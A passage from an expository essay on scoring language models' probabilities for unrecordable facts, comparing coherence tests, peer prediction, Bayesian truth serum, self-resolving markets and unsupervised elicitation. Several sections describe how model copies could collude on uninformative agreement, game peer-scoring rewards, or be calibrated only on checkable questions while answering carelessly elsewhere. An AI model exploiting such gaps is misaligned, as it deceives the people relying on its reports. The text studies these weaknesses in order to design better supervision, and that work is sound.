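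Eight of the ten runs met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability. Coherence also improved on kinds of questions the opponent hadn't bet on, such as whether A is higher than C if A is higher than B and B is higher than C. Without the opponent, the Brier penalty more than halved the profit from negations but did not improve agreement between the formats, so that improvement came from the opponent. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the profit from negations fell to zero, but one of four runs answered only 51% of the factual questions correctly. The method therefore works on small models with careful tuning, but there is no comparable evidence for the largest ones.

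The untrained 7B model also had an arbitrage profit close to zero on most kinds of question. Dragonevskiy found that this was partly because the model gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 1. A model that is certain of everything can easily be coherent, so a low profit is ambiguous unless the researcher also checks how confident the model is and how often it is right.

### Limits on an unrecorded fact

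Probabilities of 30% for a fire and 70% for no fire are coherent, but so are 90% and 10%, and no coherence test can show which pair is more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar measured profits of 0.007 to 0.008 on questions about stock returns two, five and ten years ahead. These profits show that the answers are inconsistent with each other, but not which ones are too high.

The failed test shows that at least one of the model's answers about the church is at least 7.5 points away from the probability that the evidence about the fire supports. This follows from the arbitrage profit of 0.075, which means that every coherent set of probabilities differs from 30% or from 85% by at least 7.5 points.

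Coherence can also link an unrecorded fact to claims that researchers can score. Suppose a model gives 27% to "a record will show that there was a fire" and 14% to "a record will show that there wasn't", and tests on many similar churches show that such numbers are well calibrated. The probability of a fire must then be at least 27%, because a record of a fire means there was one, and at most 86%, because a record of an undamaged church rules a fire out. A researcher could narrow this range by asking the model how often churches without records burned, but couldn't check its answer against any outcome.

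## Can unverifiable claims be scored against other reports?

Suppose two language models give the same probability to every claim that anyone will ever check. For the church of 1420, both assign 27% to a record of a fire turning up, 14% to a record of no fire, and 59% to no record at all. If no record turns up, model A assigns a 5% probability to the church having burned, and model B assigns 50%. Their overall probabilities of a fire are therefore about 30% and 57%.

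The models get the same score on every bet that anyone can settle, so no score can show which is right about the fire. Both can be coherent, so a Dutch book can't distinguish them either. Training a model on settled questions could produce either A or B, depending on how the model generalises from documented churches to undocumented ones, and the scores don't test that.

Economists and computer scientists have designed schemes that score a report against other people's reports when there is no outcome to score it against.

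### Predicting what someone else will report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) for settings such as product reviews, where there may be no objective outcome. To apply it to the church, suppose that a fire and no fire are equally likely, and that two historians each have a separate piece of evidence that is right 80% of the time. A historian whose evidence points to a fire should be 80% sure that there was one, and should therefore expect the other to report "yes" with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. For a historian whose evidence points the other way, that probability is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32.

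Each historian reports only "yes" or "no". The organiser turns a "yes" into a forecast of 68% that the other historian will also report "yes", turns a "no" into a forecast of 32%, and gives the forecast a Brier score. The expected scores below assume that the other historian is honest, and lower scores are better.

| Evidence | Reports "yes" | Reports "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Points to a fire | 0.218 | 0.347 |
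| Points to no fire | 0.347 | 0.218 |

If the other person reports honestly, you therefore maximize your expected score by reporting honestly too. This is the same property that proper scoring rules have, with the other person's report in place of the outcome.

Paying the historians for agreeing with each other would also work here, but it fails when one answer is much more common. In Miller and colleagues' example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and 85% of buyers like a good one while 45% like a bad one. A buyer who dislikes the product still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will like it, so a reward for agreement would encourage a false "like". Peer prediction instead scores the forecast that each report implies. A report of "like" implies a 71% chance that the next buyer will like the product, which is too high for someone who disliked it. With a logarithmic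 score, this buyer expects a score of −0.69 for an honest report and −0.75 for a false one.

Dishonest reporting can also be stable. If both historians always report "yes", whatever their evidence, each has a Brier score of (1 − 0.68)², or about 0.10, which is much better than the 0.218 they expect from honesty. Neither would gain by changing alone. People would have to agree on this plan, but copies of a language model could follow it without communicating, because they would share any habit of answering "yes".

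The organiser also has to know how reliable the evidence is. If the 80% figure comes from churches with records, using it for churches without records assumes that the evidence is equally reliable for both.

### Surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, works without that knowledge. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each possible answer. Let x̄ₖ be the share who give answer k, and let ȳₖ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. Someone who answers k and predicts the shares yⱼ scores

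$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

The term before the plus sign is positive if the answer is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the group predicted. The sum is a logarithmic score for the respondent's own predictions, and α is a positive number that sets its weight.

Suppose fires leave few traces, so that 40% of historians would find signs of a fire if there was one, and 10% would think they had found some if there wasn't. The two possibilities are again equally likely. A historian who finds signs should then expect 34% of the group to answer "fire", and one who finds none should expect 22%. In a large group of honest historians, the answers earn these scores, leaving out the part for predictions:

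| | Share answering "fire" | Average prediction | Score for "fire" | Score for "no fire" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There was a fire | 40% | 26% | 0.42 | −0.20 |
| There was no fire | 10% | 23% | −0.83 | 0.16 |

Most historians answer "no fire" in both cases, but the surprisingly common answer is the true one each time. Historians also expect a higher score for answering honestly. One who found signs of a fire thinks a fire is 80% likely, and expects to score 0.17 for answering "fire" and −0.12 for "no fire". One who found none thinks a fire is 40% likely, and expects −0.33 for "fire" and 0.02 for "no fire".

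Some evidence suggests that this works on people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes questionnaires that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful.

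Copies of a single language model are a poor substitute for the historians because they have no private evidence. If 40% of the copies answer "fire" and every copy predicts 40%, the average prediction equals the actual share, and the logarithm is zero for both answers. The scheme then gives no copy a reason to prefer the answer it thinks is true.

### Letting a late report settle the earlier ones

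In a self-resolving prediction market, the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have people state probabilities one after another, each seeing all the earlier reports. After every report, the market closes with a fixed probability. If the final report is r, a person who moved the forecast from q₀ to q₁ receives

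$$r\ln\frac{q_1}{q_0} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

For example, someone who raised the forecast from 50% to 80% earns 0.44 if the final report is 98% and loses 0.89 if it is 2%.

If everyone is honest, someone with a credence of 80% should expect the final report, r, to be 80% on average, because expecting a higher report would already be a reason to be more confident. The payment is linear in r, so the expected payment is the same as if the fire itself settled the market, and the logarithmic score rewards honesty.

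However, a person could try to profit by misleading whoever reports last. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay the last few people a flat fee and score only those who reported earlier. A single lie can then hardly change the result, because so much independent evidence arrives between a scored report and the final one. Their design also removes the reward for uninformative agreement, because people who all repeat the same number never improve on the previous forecast and so earn nothing.

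The proof assumes that everyone reasons perfectly from the same prior probabilities and that their evidence is independent once the truth is fixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) expresses doubt that markets can settle themselves in practice. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled on its final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market was right about 75% of the replications. But the traders had believed that real outcomes would settle it, so its success is not evidence that markets work when traders know that real outcomes won't settle them.

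With language models, independence is the most doubtful assumption. A late report is better informed than an early one only if the models in between contributed new information. Suppose ten models all learned about the fire from the same mistaken chronicle, and each treats its own belief as new evidence that multiplies the odds by four. Even odds then become 4¹⁰ to 1, or more than a million to one, and the models that raised the forecast early score well for supporting a false claim. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that some groups of small models reached confident agreement on false claims when they exchanged credences.

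### Models that share their mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, and they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models that shared a developer or underlying design, and among more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the other models often outvoted those that were right.

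Models that share errors can still have an incentive to report honestly, since honest models with the same misconception predict each other's reports very well. But shared errors make agreement less informative. In the example with two historians who are each right 80% of the time, two independent reports of a fire raise its probability to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If there is a 50% chance that both relied on the same document, two reports raise it only to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.12), or 86%. If they certainly used the same document, the probability stays at 80% after the second report.

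*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) concludes that agreement between models from different companies is not itself evidence of correctness. It found that GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models shared some confident wrong answers on GPQA, a set of very hard four-option science questions, although the sample had only 12 such errors. The conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because agreement between partly independent models is still some evidence, as the 86% shows. But a researcher needs to measure how often the models are wrong together, using questions with known answers.

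### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to written answers. A small model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, and then estimates it again after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read, s, is scored by how much it helped to predict the answer of the target, t:

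$$\ln P(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln P(A_t)$$

If reading an answer raises the target's probability from 1% to 4%, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often guess others' mistakes, but someone who doesn't understand it can't predict a good answer.

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields and used the answer keys only to check the results. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model used in scoring was about 60 times smaller than the model being trained. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

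The method did much better in some fields than in others. These are the correlations between average score and average accuracy:

| Field | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

In general knowledge, higher scores went with lower accuracy. A claim about a medieval fire is much closer to general knowledge and the humanities than to mathematics, so the method seems least reliable for the kind of claim that needs it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' prior beliefs may differ less on scientific subjects.

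The method also depends on the share of honest participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive. The method worked better with a much smaller expert, probably because that model couldn't work out the answers itself and had to rely on the text it was given.

Even in theory, the method rewards a model for reporting its own answer, which may be wrong. The theorem also concerns average scores, while the training used only the best and worst answers to each question, a difference that can matter. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that, without strong assumptions, no existing mechanism naturally keeps honesty the best strategy for every reward that rises with the score. They propose a new mechanism that does so for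 yes-or-no reports.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that is zero for a model that always gives the same label. Three models label a series of answers as right or wrong. For each pair of models, a program counts how often both label an answer right (a), how often both label it wrong (d), and how often they disagree in each direction (b and c). The reward is based on the product of ad − bc from two separate batches of answers.

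If half of 100 answers are right, and two checkers each judge 80% of them correctly and independently, then on average they agree on "right" 34 times and on "wrong" 34 times, and disagree 16 times in each direction. Multiplying the two agreement counts and subtracting the product of the two disagreement counts gives 34 × 34 − 16 × 16 = 900. If one checker always says "right", two of the four counts are zero and so is the result. But if both checkers say "right" to the longer half of the answers and "wrong" to the rest, the counts are 50, 0, 0 and 50, which gives 2,500, so they score far higher by agreeing on length than by honestly judging correctness.

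Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the models' judgements are independent once the truth is fixed. They justify the assumption by noting that the models run separately, but models that run separately can still have learned the same bias.

In the experiments, the models adjusted their labels over ten rounds without changing their weights. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the majority's accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 60.0% for the best of the other methods. Much of the gain came from the weaker models catching up, since the best single model had started at 62.7%. On GPQA, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from random guessing.

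### Labels that predict one another

A single model can also be used to check its own labels against each other. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a set of unlabelled claims xᵢ and search for "true" and "false" labels yᵢ that the model finds easy to predict from all the others. They call this mutual predictability and measure it by

$$\sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims})$$

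The search usually starts with eight random labels, then adds or changes one label at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the total. Labelling every claim "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so Wen and colleagues add a penalty for contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct. They then train the model on the labels it produced.

The trained model was almost as accurate as one trained on the real labels. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it judged 90.9% of answers correctly, compared with 92.0% for the other model. For solutions to school mathematics problems, the figures were 77.0% and 78.1%. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of these results, so they repeated the work with a file from which they had removed the real labels. They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It did about as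 well overall as one trained on human labels, with better scores for chat and safety but worse ones for mathematics and code.

But labels can be easy to predict from one another without being true. Labels for what historians believe might fit together as neatly as labels for what happened, and on well-documented history the two sets would be nearly the same. Wen and colleagues show the method's limits with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. Nothing would lead the model to connect mentions of the sun with good poetry, and the method did no better than guessing. It can find only concepts already prominent in the model, so it finds the truth only if truth is the most prominent pattern in the claims.

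In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a method related to Wen and colleagues' that needs less compute, along with several methods that read a model's internal activity. They asked for the factual correctness of a set of political statements, but nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness. When they mixed mathematics with political opinions, which have no agreed answer, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, since people most want these methods when they have no labels to check them with.

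### Hidden records and new finds

The remaining option is to test the model on records it hasn't seen. A developer could leave a random tenth of all surviving church accounts out of a model's training data, ask the model about those churches, and score its answers. This would test whether the model can predict facts it hasn't read. It wouldn't distinguish model A from model B, because every church in the test has a record. In the earlier example of 1,000 churches, 66% of the documented ones had fires, but only about 5% of the 590 undocumented ones did.

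New finds are more useful if they come from the undocumented churches. Suppose archaeologists choose 50 of the 590 at random and dig for a burnt layer, and that each dig shows conclusively whether the church burned. Model A gives each church a 5% chance of having burned, which implies two or three fires among the 50. Model B gives each a 50% chance, which implies 25. If the archaeologists find three, model A's average Brier score is 0.06 and model B's is 0.25. The result is also good evidence about the other 540 churches, because the 50 were chosen at random.

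Most finds don't come about this way. Builders might report a charred beam but would hardly report the lack of one. To treat such finds as a sample of the facts that stay unrecorded, a researcher has to assume that

$$P(\text{fire} \mid x, \text{record found}) = P(\text{fire} \mid x, \text{no record ever found})$$

where x is everything the forecaster knows about a church. This allows recorded and unrecorded churches to differ in many ways. Rich churches may burn less often and keep better accounts, for instance, provided that the forecaster knows which churches were rich. But among churches that look the same to the forecaster, a fire and its absence must be equally likely to leave a record, as with the called-off bets discussed earlier.

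Found records alone can't confirm this assumption, but a researcher can replace it with a range. Suppose 40% of newly found records show a fire, and historians think a fire makes a record between one and four times as likely to turn up. A share of 40% is odds of 2 to 3, and dividing those by four gives 1 to 6, or about 14%. The share of all such churches that burned is therefore between 14% and 40%. People can debate that range using evidence on how archives survive.

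Hidden records could also give a forecaster a reason to be honest about everything. Miller and colleagues note that an organiser who has independent information could simply pay people for predicting it. If forecasters can't tell which questions have a hidden answer, they do best to answer all of them honestly. But a language model in training may be able to tell. If documented churches come with longer descriptions, the model could learn to be calibrated on those and write anything about the rest.

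Random excavations can't verify every fact. For example, no dig will show what the York cook ate on 4 May 1300. A researcher who wanted to score forecasts of medieval dinners would have to rely on written records, which are more likely to describe feasts than ordinary meals.
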